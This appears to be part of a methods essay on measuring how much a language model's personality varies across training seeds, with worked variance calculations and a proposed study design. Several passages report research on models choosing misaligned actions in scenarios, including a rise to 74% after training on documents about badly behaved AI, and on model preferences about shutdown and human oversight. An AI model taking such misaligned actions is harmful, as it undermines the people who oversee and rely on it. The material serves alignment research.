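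Brennan's example is a writing test in which several raters mark essays on several topics. The variance between people is 0.25. The variance for person × topic is 0.15, for person × rater 0.04, and for everything else that affects people's relative scores 0.12. If each person writes on three topics and two raters mark every essay, the error variance is

0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between people. Here it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

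This coefficient is a form of intraclass correlation, which Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, define as the correlation between two measurements of the same target. They show that its value depends heavily on what counts as error. In their example, four judges rate six targets, and some judges are much more generous than others. The correlation for a single rating is 0.29 if differences in generosity count as error and 0.71 if they do not. The second version is right for sibling runs, because an item that attracts high scores raises every run's score equally, just as a generous judge raises every target's.

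The correlation between the true scores of two runs of the same recipe equals one minus the yardstick ratio from earlier. It is also an intraclass correlation, with recipes as the targets.

A generalisability coefficient also depends on how widely the researcher wants to generalise. If Brennan's investigator cares only about the three topics in the test, a person's particular skill at those topics counts as true variance instead of error. With the same data, the true variance rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the error variance falls to 0.04, and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. Similarly, if a study gives sibling runs a single questionnaire, its estimate of the run variance includes any differences that appear only on that questionnaire.

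Those differences can be large. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured models' preferences among 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Each model answered in five prompt formats, with five repeats. In some formats, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it said how much of one was worth a given amount of the other. The generalisability coefficient for a model's profile across the 15 outcomes was only 0.35. Hung calculated that doubling the repeats to ten would raise it to 0.38, while doubling the formats to ten would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

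The analysis covers only five models because three others gave too few usable answers, and the five all come from different recipes. It also measured preferences, which may depend more on the question format than personality does.

### Word ratings from ten models

Kriegmair and Wulff fitted the crossed model to the 74.9 million word ratings in *Machine individuality*, with words in place of items and models in place of runs. Ten models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales, including how exciting, how concrete and how masculine or feminine each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each scale.

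Agreement among the models about how words differ accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. The model × word component, which reflects how individual models differ in rating particular words, accounted for 16.9%. This component ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. To check that the method does not create this component, the researchers simulated ratings without it and fitted the same statistical model to them. The component's estimated share stayed below 0.033% on every scale.

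These models have different training recipes, so the model × word variance component would probably be smaller across ten runs of one recipe, but nobody has measured this.

The 16.9% also doesn't measure how much the models differ in a trait such as extraversion. Kriegmair and Wulff treat the model × word component as individuality and a model's average rating as bias, because a model that rates every word as exciting may just favour one end of the scale. But on a balanced personality scale, a run's average measures the trait, and the run × item component counts as error.

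However, a model's deviations on individual words were related across scales. When the researchers predicted a model's deviations on each scale from deviations on the other 13, the model's own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance as other models' deviations did. A model's unusual readings of questionnaire items may also form a pattern, which an average trait score would miss.

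### A worked estimate

Suppose a laboratory trains ten runs of a recipe and gives each one 60 extraversion items, half of them reverse-keyed, with five repeats. The ten average scores have a variance of 0.0225, or a standard deviation of 0.15. The invented variance components combine like this:

| Source | Component | Divide by | Contribution to the variance of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run × item | 0.60 | 60 | 0.0100 |
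| Residual | 0.25 | 300 | 0.0008 |
| Total error | | | 0.0108 |
| Run (0.0225 − 0.0108) | 0.0117 | 1 | 0.0117 |

The estimated run variance is 0.0117, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.11. Statistical software usually calculates this variance from mean squares, which are sums of squares divided by their degrees of freedom. The mean square for runs is 300 × 0.0225 = 6.75, and the mean square for run × item is 5 × 0.60 + 0.25 = 3.25. Their difference, 3.50, divided by 300 is again 0.0117.

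Subtracting only the residual would give an estimate of 0.0217, nearly twice as high. That would be correct for these 60 items, but part of it comes from how each run happens to respond to those particular items. The runs would rank somewhat differently on a different set of 60.

Doubling the repeats to ten would reduce the error only from 0.0108 to 0.0104, whereas doubling the items would reduce it to 0.0054. Brennan gives a similar case from a performance test. Five tasks with three raters each gave a generalisability coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater each gave 0.82 despite needing fewer ratings.

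On a balanced scale, response bias makes the formula subtract too much error. After flipping, a run biased towards high numbers scores too high on forward-keyed items and too low on reverse-keyed ones. These differences add to the run × item component, even though they cancel out in the scale average. If half of the 0.60 were response bias, the real error would be 0.0058 and the run variance 0.0167. Adding a run × keying term to the model corrects for this and also gives an estimate of how much the runs differ in bias.

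The generalisability coefficient in the example is 0.0117/0.0225, or 0.52. For a simple design like this one, it equals Cronbach's alpha, and psychologists would consider an alpha of 0.52 poor. But the coefficient is low here because the runs are alike, not because the test is bad. The same test with the same error would reach 0.97 among models whose true scores had a variance of 0.36. Brennan recommends reporting the error variance with any such coefficient. This is essential in a study of convergence, because a precise test of nearly identical runs can produce the same coefficient as a poor test of very different ones.

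To compare the run variance with the total variance, the laboratory also needs the recipe variance. Suppose it trains five runs of each of many recipes, the runs within a recipe again have an observed variance of 0.0225, and the recipes' averages have a variance of 0.0445. Chance differences between runs contribute 0.0225/5 = 0.0045 to the variance of the averages, so the recipe variance is 0.0445 − 0.0045 = 0.04. The ratio of run variance to total variance is then 0.0117/0.0517, or about 0.23. The recipe variance is slightly overestimated if runs of the same recipe interpret some items in the same unusual way.

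Subtraction can also give a negative result. If the average scores had a variance of 0.008, the estimate would be 0.008 − 0.0108 = −0.0028. A variance can't be negative, so researchers usually report zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does for automated essay marking. Zero is then the best estimate, but the runs may still differ. With ten runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would still extend to 0.13. Hung had to set the model component to zero for four of the 15 outcomes, and interprets this as a failure to separate differences between the models from noise.

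### How the number of runs limits precision

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain, even if the test has no error at all. The table shows the 95% interval as a multiple of the estimate, assuming that true scores follow a bell curve:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 1.4 |

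With three runs and an estimate of 0.11, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.69. At 0.69, two runs would typically differ by about one point on the five-point scale.

The limits come from the chi-square distribution, which describes how much a variance estimated from a small sample tends to miss the true value. For N runs with a standard deviation of s, they are

s × √((N − 1)/χ²)

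where χ² is the upper or lower 2.5% point of the distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten runs these points are 19.0 and 2.70.

When the test has error, we apply the limits to the observed standard deviation and then subtract the error variance. In the worked example, 0.15 becomes 0.103 at the lower limit and 0.274 at the upper one. Squaring these and subtracting 0.0108 gives about −0.0002, which we set to 0, and 0.064. The interval for the run standard deviation is therefore 0 to about 0.25. The ten runs are compatible with no difference between runs, and also with a typical gap of 0.36 between two runs.

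A longer test narrows this interval by reducing measurement error. But even if the laboratory removed all of that error and the estimate stayed at 0.11, the interval would still run from 0.07 to 0.20. Narrowing it further would require more runs.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* found the same limit in practice. The study fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six seeds and compared its error rates for speakers with different accents. Enlarging the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the uncertainty interval for a single run nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. The differences between runs therefore came from training, not from the choice of recordings.

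They also turned the spread into a rule for comparing two systems with one run each. Two runs of the same recipe differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) only 5% of the time, so a smaller difference is weak evidence that the systems differ. With the observed standard deviation of 0.15 in our example, the threshold is 0.42. A gap of 0.4 between A and B falls just below it, and about 6% of pairs from the same recipe would differ by at least that much. The researchers caution that thresholds based on six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

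Generalisability coefficients are just as uncertain when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether models keep their relative safety when the benchmark or the scaffold (the software around the model) changes. The coefficient, estimated from five models, was 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.88.

### Testing for convergence

Researchers often test whether groups differ by dividing the variance between them by the variance that error alone would produce. In the worked example, this ratio, called F, is 0.0225/0.0108, or 2.08. If the runs had identical traits, a ratio at least this high would occur about 3% of the time, so the differences between runs are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

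A non-significant result would not have shown that the runs had converged, because a small study often misses real differences. If the true standard deviation between runs were 0.11, this test would miss it about half the time with ten runs and about two-thirds of the time with five. A laboratory could make convergence look more likely by training fewer runs or using a shorter questionnaire.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter and checks whether the data rule this out. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (Campbell and Lakens, 2019) develops such a test for the share of variance that lies between groups. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses Δ, the smallest share that would matter. The researcher then concludes that the real share is smaller than Δ only if the observed F would be surprisingly low for a real share of Δ.

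Their test treats the groups in the study as the only ones of interest. Seeds are a random sample of many possible seeds, so for our question it makes more sense to test the run variance itself. Let δ be the smallest run standard deviation that would matter. Then calculate

Q = (N − 1) × (observed variance of average scores) / (δ² + error variance)

If the true run standard deviation were δ, Q would follow the chi-square distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. The researcher can conclude that it is smaller than δ if Q falls below the lower 5% point, which is 3.33 for ten runs. In the worked example, the conclusion depends on δ:

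| δ | Q | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.98 | A spread of 0.20 remains possible |
| 0.25 | 2.76 | The spread is smaller than 0.25 |

With δ at 0.25, the F test and the equivalence test are both significant, so the runs differ, but by less than the amount that matters. Campbell and Lakens describe such results as significant but not meaningful. If neither test is significant, the study is inconclusive.

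The result means little if the researcher picks δ after seeing it, since some value will always pass. Natural choices are a fixed fraction of the spread between recipes or the smallest difference that users notice.

A study with few runs will often fail an equivalence test even when the runs have converged. If the runs in our example had identical traits and δ were 0.20, a study with three runs would pass about 21% of the time, one with five about 50% and one with ten about 92%. A laboratory that hopes to demonstrate convergence therefore has a reason to train more runs.

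### The split-half check

A simpler check is to divide a test into two halves and see whether the runs that score high on one half also score high on the other. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, did this with 60,000 runs of the same image classifier, each trained with a different seed and tested on 10,000 photographs. The best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

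Jordan then compared the runs' results on two sets of 5,000 photographs. The quarter of runs that did best on the first set beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the most accurate run on the first set was no better than average on the second. The lucky seeds had produced classifiers that happened to suit the photographs in the first set, rather than better classifiers overall.

In the crossed model, this means the run × item component is large and the run component is close to zero. Whether a run recognised one photograph barely predicted whether it would recognise another. For instance, 36.2% of runs recognised one photograph and 60.7% recognised a second. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would recognise both, and 21.83% did.

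Jordan also derived an estimate of the true variance between runs that needs only one answer per item:

true variance = n/(n − 1) × (variance of the test score − sum of the single items' variances / n²)

Here n is the number of items, and all the variances are across runs. If runs' results on different items are independent, the two terms in the brackets are equal and the estimate is zero. The estimate is positive if the runs that do well on some items also tend to do well on others. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the test, so real differences in accuracy made up about a twentieth of the observed variance.

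Not every kind of training gave this result:

| Model | Observed standard deviation | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Image classifier, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The two versions of BERT had learned the same task from the same data, so a researcher could not have told from the observed spread alone how much of it was true variance between runs. Jordan also found at least six times as much true variance when the test photographs came from a different distribution than the training photographs. Personality items may likewise be unfamiliar to an assistant, so the near-zero variance of the fully trained classifiers is a poor guide to how much questionnaire scores would vary between runs.

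To apply the check to personality, a researcher can split the 60 extraversion items into two halves of 30, each with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items so that response bias does not make the halves agree. The covariance between the scores on the two halves estimates the run variance, because the halves share only the runs' traits.

In the worked example, the expected correlation between the halves is

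0.0117 / (0.0117 + 0.60/30 + 0.25/150) = 0.35

The standard formula for doubling the length of a test, 2r/(1 + r), converts the split-half correlation of 0.35 to 0.52, which is the generalisability coefficient from before. So the split-half check adds no information when the halves are random. It is also imprecise with few runs. Jordan had thousands, but with ten runs a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.80.

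The check is more informative when the two halves use different kinds of measurement, such as ratings and everyday scenarios, or a questionnaire and a measure of how the model treats users.

### From single traits to whole profiles

A and B could have similar scores on each trait and still have recognisably different profiles. To study whole profiles, we replace the run variance with a covariance matrix. For the Big Five, it contains a variance for each of the five traits and ten covariances, which show whether runs that score high on one trait tend to score high on another.

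The estimate again comes from subtracting error. Brennan illustrates this with two scores whose observed covariance is 0.437. Of this, 0.118 comes from errors that affect both scores in the same direction, which leaves a true covariance of 0.319. Analysing each trait separately would miss such shared errors, which can arise in a personality test if one prompt wording makes a model answer both the extraversion and the agreeableness items more warmly.

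The covariances between traits help identify what the seed changed. If the traits vary independently across runs, the seed has altered several aspects of personality. If runs that score high on the four desirable traits also score low on neuroticism, the seed may mainly have changed how flatteringly a model describes itself. The variance of each trait across runs could be the same in both cases.

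A single number for how much two runs differ is the distance between their profiles:

distance² = (difference in openness)² + … + (difference in neuroticism)²

Measurement error always increases the expected distance, because a squared error can't be negative. Each trait contributes twice its variance to the average squared distance between two runs, so if all five traits had the variances in our worked example, that average would be 10 × 0.0225 = 0.225. Error accounts for 0.108 of this, and subtracting it reduces the typical distance from 0.47 to 0.34.

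An identification test shows whether a run can be recognised from its profile. The researcher gives every run two questionnaires with different items and removes the labels from the second set of profiles. A computer then pairs each profile in the first set with one in the second so that the total distance is as small as possible. If the seed has no effect on the profile, the pairs are random. With ten runs, an average of one pair would then be correct, and four or more would be correct about 2% of the time.

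This is a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from shuffled labels. The scores need not follow a bell curve, and the test uses all five traits at once, so it can detect a pattern of differences that are too small to establish trait by trait. But it does not show how large the differences are, and a stable response bias can also make a run identifiable unless the scales are balanced.

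A permutation test on only a few seeds can't produce a very small p-value. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* trained the speech recogniser with three seeds at each of three levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of unequal error rates between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. The paper reports p = 0.009, based on shuffling the seed labels within each compression level 10,000 times. But nine models allow only 36 arrangements that differ in more than the names of the seeds, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. The correct value is probably this minimum, which is still below 0.05 but is weaker evidence than the reported value.

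### Checking for clusters

Variances and distances do not show whether runs fall into separate clusters, as they would if training had several attractors. A study with few runs can easily miss a cluster. If runs were split evenly between two clusters, five runs would all come from the same one 6% of the time. If one cluster contained only 12% of runs, like the smaller basin of the fine-tuned BERT models, ten runs would miss it 28% of the time and 25 runs 4% of the time.

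It is also easy to find clusters that do not exist. Splitting a single bell curve at its mean produces two groups whose difference accounts for 64% of the variance, and in a small sample the best split often accounts for more. To be convincing, two clusters must account for more of the variance than the best split of runs that come from a single cluster.

The researcher can make this comparison by simulating many sets of ten profiles from a single cluster with the same mean, covariance matrix and measurement error as the real runs, then finding the best split of each set. If only a few of the simulated sets split as cleanly as the real one, the clusters are probably real. Hung's study shows why the comparison is necessary. The measured share of the models' preference differences that depended on the prompt format was 88%, but simulated data in which the format had no effect still gave an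 average of 28%.

If a split passes this test, the researcher can check whether a questionnaire with different items divides the runs in the same way.

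## Designing the experiment

A researcher needs a set of runs that share a recipe and differ only by chance to use these estimates. Chang and colleagues came closest to producing one, though they measured refusals instead of personality. They took base models from 25 pretraining recipes with three seeds each, then post-trained each one twice, changing only the seed, which produced 150 models. A personality study could copy this design with a few additions.

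### Separating the seeds

A researcher can measure the total variance between runs by changing the initial weights, the order of the pretraining data, the fine-tuning seed and the reinforcement learning seed all at once. Finding the sources of that variance requires varying the four factors separately, in a crossed or nested design.

Two factors are crossed if every version of one occurs with every version of the other. For example, three sets of initial weights and three data orders make nine pretraining runs. The effect of the pretraining seed, p in the earlier formula, then splits into three parts:

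p = w + d + wd

Here w is the effect of the initial weights, d is the effect of the data order, and wd is the effect of their particular combination.

A factor is nested in another if each of its versions belongs to only one version of the other, as each pupil belongs to one school. Reinforcement learning seeds are nested in the fine-tuned models, because two models write different answers even with the same seed. Fine-tuning seeds can be crossed with base models, meaning each seed is used with every base model, because one seed can put the examples in the same order for all of them. Crossing would show whether some orders shift every model's personality profile in the same direction.

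With nested factors, the researcher splits the variance between the levels by the same kind of subtraction that gave the recipe variance.

Chang and colleagues split the variance in their models' overall refusal rates in a similar way. The recipe accounted for 49%, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Combining the last two gives a ratio of run variance to total variance of about 0.5. The 95% interval for the recipe's share was 12% to 70%, so the split is quite uncertain even with 150 models.

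| Layout | What the researcher can estimate |
|---|---|
| New seeds at every stage, one assistant per pretraining run | p, f and g added together |
| Grid of initial weights and data orders | w, d and wd |
| Several fine-tuning seeds for each base model | p separately from f |
| Several reinforcement learning seeds for each fine-tuned model | f separately from g |
| One base model, many post-training seeds | f and g, but not p |

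Varying one factor at a time can mislead, because it counts the effect of the combination twice. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied, with five runs in each row:

| What varied | Standard deviation | Variance (× 10⁻⁵) | Parts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 | 6.7 | w, d, wd |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 | 5.8 | w, wd |
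| Data order only | 0.0072 | 5.2 | d, wd |

The last two variances add up to 11.0, which is 4.3 more than the variance when both factors changed. If the three-part formula holds, this excess is the variance of wd, and it makes up more than half of the total variance. Five runs per row are too few for a reliable figure, but Chang and colleagues found something similar. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.822 between runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order, and at 0.823 between runs that shared neither.

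Thomas (*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*) instead concluded from a hobby project with a 163-million-parameter model that the initial weights matter most. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.012 when the initial weights varied and 0.009 when the later randomness (mainly dropout) varied. But with three runs in each group, chance alone would produce a difference this large about a third of the time.

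If most of the effect comes from the combination of the two factors, there is little reason to train a full grid of large models. A grid of small models could test whether it does. If it does, the main experiment could vary both factors together through a single seed, as *PolyPythias* did.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

The experiment should also repeat one run with the same seed. If both runs produce exactly the same weights, any difference between the two models' scores must come from the test. If the weights differ, training has some randomness that the seed does not control.

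Thomas got bit-for-bit identical weights from two training runs that used the same seed, more than a month apart and on different machines of the same type.

Chang and colleagues found that fixing the seed did not make training reproducible. In short trials with a billion-parameter model, runs with the same seed, code and settings differed by a few millionths of the weights' size after the first step and by 2% by step 100. A complete rerun ended 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed. After post-training, the refusal patterns of models from same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. On harmless requests, same-seed runs were no more alike than runs with different seeds.

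Rounding is a likely cause, as it was when Feng and colleagues divided their batches differently. A graphics processor (GPU) adds the parts of each weight update in whatever order they arrive, and *FoldAttention* (2026) explains that this order affects the last digits of the result. Software can fix the order, but this slows FlashAttention-3, a widely used program, by up to 38% and its successor by up to 25%. *DASH* (2026) offers a schedule that makes the fixed-order calculation up to 1.28 times faster.

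Reinforcement learning also requires text generation that repeats exactly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers have achieved this and extended it to whole reinforcement learning runs. The first version slowed generation by about 62%, and a later one by about 34%. The researcher still has to use the same hardware and divide each batch the same way.

A study of run variance does not depend on exact repetition. A same-seed rerun that diverges is simply another run of the recipe.

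### A second recipe

The researcher also needs models from other recipes for comparison. Adding one recipe can show that the test detects a real difference in training, but a total of two recipes gives almost no information about the recipe variance, just as two runs give almost none about the run variance.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides a better standard of comparison. It includes the base models that Chang and colleagues used and models of 13 smaller sizes, all trained on the same 25 datasets. Only the billion-parameter models have three complete runs, because the second and third runs at other sizes stop after a quarter of the training. The recipes differ only in their data, so they probably produce more similar personalities than different companies' recipes do. The ratio of run variance to total variance would then be higher than among commercial assistants.

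A researcher can also change the training data deliberately to shift a model's disposition. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The paper then tested the models on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the positive documents and 51% for one trained with documents about badly behaved AI. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and still 9% for the one trained with the positive documents.

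The researchers had the resources for only one run per condition, so the rise from 45% to 51% may be due to the seed. The fall is much more convincing because they added the positive documents to six versions, at different stages and with different surrounding data, and all six scored below 10%.

However, the Big Five scores barely differed between versions. If a personality study used these recipes for comparison, the recipe variance would be close to zero and the ratio close to 1, even if the runs were very similar. The comparison therefore needs a recipe that changes the trait being measured. For extraversion, this could be character training that makes an assistant more outgoing.

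### Testing small models

The main obstacle is that most public sets of repeated runs consist of small base models, which have no settled character. Chang and colleagues released 150 post-trained models, but each has only a billion parameters. Chat models of that size may not respond to the content of a questionnaire. When Meyer and colleagues tested a 300-item questionnaire, five models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and gemma-3-1b-it, each gave the same number for every item. Ten runs of such a model could have identical profiles whatever their seeds. The five also included models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, so a larger model does not guarantee usable answers.

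One way round this is to read the probability of each option instead of the answer the model gives. Here are invented probabilities for two runs:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |

The most likely answer is the same in both runs, but the averages differ by 0.4. Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which data would suit larger ones, and found that answer probabilities were at least as useful for this as counts of correct answers.

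Probabilities still contain response bias. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reduced it by asking each multiple-choice question four times, so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaging the results. On a rating scale, the researcher can ask each question twice, reversing the meaning of the numbers the second time, and average the results.

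For a base model that cannot use a rating scale, the researcher could measure the probability the model assigns to prewritten replies, as Song and colleagues did. Long replies are less probable simply because they contain more words, so the researcher has to adjust for length.

Scenario choices are closer to behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* measured personality with about 8,000 questions, each offering two responses showing a high level of the trait and two showing a low level. The model that had seen little text about AI scored closer to chance than the others, which the researchers attribute to a poor idea of how an AI would behave. A middling score can therefore reflect confusion rather than a moderate level of the trait. Adding some questions with obvious answers would help distinguish the two.

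The researcher could also let the models write freely and have another model rate the text. This avoids the rating scale but adds the rater's errors. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) reports that even GPT-4.1 struggled to rate short German messages. On messages that people had also rated, GPT-4.1 mini was only about 30% accurate for communion, or warmth. Current models are probably better raters, but a short message still contains little evidence about its author. Using many long texts and the same rater for every run would reduce the problem.

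The last option is to give every base model the same short fine-tuning so that it can answer questions. The fine-tuning may make the runs alike, however. If the examples show a friendly assistant, every run will learn to be friendly. Teaching only the format would be safer, for example by having the models rate factual statements, half true and half false. The researcher could then repeat the study with different examples to see whether the result holds. Chang and colleagues made this kind of check by replacing their safety data. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between refusal patterns by 0.178 with the new data and 0.175 with the old.

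If the study is about finished assistants, any similarity that post-training creates is real convergence, because post-training is part of how those assistants are made. The similarity is misleading only if the researcher attributes it to pretraining.

### What the runs would cost

Magnusson and colleagues use a common rule for the number of operations in training:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

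Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens requires 6 × 10²⁰ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this would take one GPU about 420 hours. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 29,000 GPU-hours.

Actual runs take longer than the rule predicts. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours for each billion-parameter rerun. For the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, the rule gives about 16,000 GPU-hours, while the paper reports about 20,000, including post-training. It puts the cost at $35,000 per model, or $1.75 per GPU-hour. At that price, ten of the billion-parameter runs would cost about $13,000, and ten of the 7-billion-parameter runs would cost at least $510,000.

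Post-training is much cheaper. Chang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours per model, without reinforcement learning. With their figures, a researcher could choose among these designs:

| Design | New pretraining runs | Post-trained models | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pretraining runs, two post-training seeds each | 10 | 20 | 8,050 |
| One pretraining run, 20 post-training seeds | 1 | 20 | 1,345 |
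| One pretraining run, 240 post-training seeds | 1 | 240 | 7,945 |
| 75 public base models, two post-training seeds each | 0 | 150 | 4,500 |

Branching one pretraining run into 240 models would measure the effect of post-training seeds very precisely. All the models would share a pretraining seed, though, so for the overall refusal rate this design would have captured only about 37% of the run variance (19 of the 51 percentage points). Branching makes sense for testing Roon's claim, but it can't show whether a company could recover a personality by training from scratch.

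The public base models are the best choice for a first personality study. Twenty-five recipes with three runs each provide 50 degrees of freedom, compared with nine from ten runs of one recipe. If the run variance is similar across recipes, pooling them narrows the 95% interval for the standard deviation across runs to between 0.84 and 1.24 times the estimate. Chang and colleagues have already trained and released the 150 models, so the study could use them without further training, provided they respond to the content of the questions.

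### Testing for an attractor

To test for an attractor, the researcher should measure the models at successive checkpoints. Their personalities may converge and diverge in phases, as next-token predictions did in the study by Fehlauer and colleagues, and a single measurement could fall in any phase.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which complicates these measurements. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, it fell from 0.0003 to 0.000012 during the main stage. A lower learning rate makes scores change less whether or not there is an attractor, so a plateau at the end of training is weak evidence of one. The researcher should look for a plateau while the learning rate is still high.

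A stronger test is to disturb a run and then resume ordinary training. The researcher copies a checkpoint and briefly trains one copy on conversations with a very outgoing assistant. The other copy gets the same number of steps on ordinary data. Both then continue on the same ordinary data in the same order. Suppose the first copy starts this phase 0.5 points higher in extraversion. If the gap shrinks to 0.30, 0.18 and 0.11 after equal stretches of training, each stretch closes about 40% of the remaining gap, so k in the attractor equation is about 0.4. If the gap stays near 0.5, training does not pull the trait toward a particular value.

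The researcher should also push copies in the opposite direction and, to check for several attractors, by a larger amount.

A return could also be mere forgetting, because further training tends to erase recent learning of any kind. To check, the researcher can teach another copy an arbitrary habit, such as using an invented word. If the habit fades as fast as the added extraversion, the return is weak evidence about personality.

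Resuming training of a billion-parameter model for 10 billion tokens would take about 75 GPU-hours at the speed that Chang and colleagues achieved. Five copies (one pushed in each of two directions, one given a large push, one taught an arbitrary habit and one left undisturbed) would take about 375 GPU-hours, half as many as one pretraining run.

Some effects of early training last. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained new models for 500 steps on sequences of brackets before ordinary pretraining. At 3 billion parameters, these models still did better on language tasks than models trained without the brackets, even after 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Replacing the brackets with 500 steps of ordinary text made little difference, so the benefit came from the brackets rather than the extra training.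 The study measured abilities rather than personality traits, but its result is a reason not to assume that long training removes every early influence.

*Alignment Pretraining* offers a partial example for dispositions. The researchers trained copies of a finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about either good or bad AI behaviour. The copies then chose the misaligned action 1% and 74% of the time, respectively. After identical post-training, the figures were 14% and 48%, so post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

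The researchers also continued training post-trained models on more than 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment stayed at about the level it had reached after post-training. They interpret this as evidence that the disposition is robust. We would also expect this result if the trait were unconstrained, since training on code and multiple-choice questions puts little pressure on a model to become more or less aligned. The disturbance test should therefore resume the company's full training recipe, because a narrow part of it may put no pressure on the trait.

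### A protocol

The researcher should fix the main choices before testing the models. Chang and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and reported those that failed. For instance, they had predicted that the model judging refusals would be at least 90% accurate, and it reached 88%. A personality study of one recipe could use these settings:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Runs | Ten pretraining runs, each with two fine-tuning seeds and two reinforcement learning seeds per fine-tuned model, for 40 assistants |
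| Yardstick | At least ten other recipes with two or more runs each |
| Controls | One same-seed repeat, and one recipe with character training that changes the trait |
| Items | 60 per trait, half of them reverse-keyed, plus scenario questions and ordinary requests |
| Repeats | Five per item in fresh conversations, with the same wordings and option orders for every run |
| Checkpoints | At least five in each stage of training |
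| Margin | A run standard deviation of 0.2 points on the five-point scale |
| Exclusions | Only for failed training or unusable answers, with results also reported for all runs |

Ten pretraining runs are a practical minimum, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. With three fine-tuning runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The ten base models yield 40 assistants, four from each, so the assistants do not count as 40 independent runs.

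The testing is modest by comparison. Five traits with 60 items each, repeated five times, require 1,500 ratings per assistant, or 60,000 in all. That is fewer than the roughly 258,000 answers Contreras collected from 25 models.

The margin of 0.2 is only a suggestion. If the interval for the run standard deviation includes it, the study is inconclusive and the researcher needs more runs. Otherwise, the results point to one of the four hypotheses:

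| Questionnaire scores across runs | Scenarios and behaviour | After a push | Best-supported hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, spread below the margin | Also one narrow cluster | Runs return to the recipe's average | One attractor |
| Separate clusters | The same runs group together | Runs return after a small push but change cluster after a large one | Several attractors |
| Smooth spread above the margin | Runs keep roughly the same order | The change remains | Unconstrained trait |
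| One cluster, spread below the margin | Also one narrow cluster | The change remains | Unconstrained trait, with runs that started alike |
| One cluster, spread below the margin | Runs clearly differ | Behaviour changes but questionnaire scores do not | Convergence made by the test |
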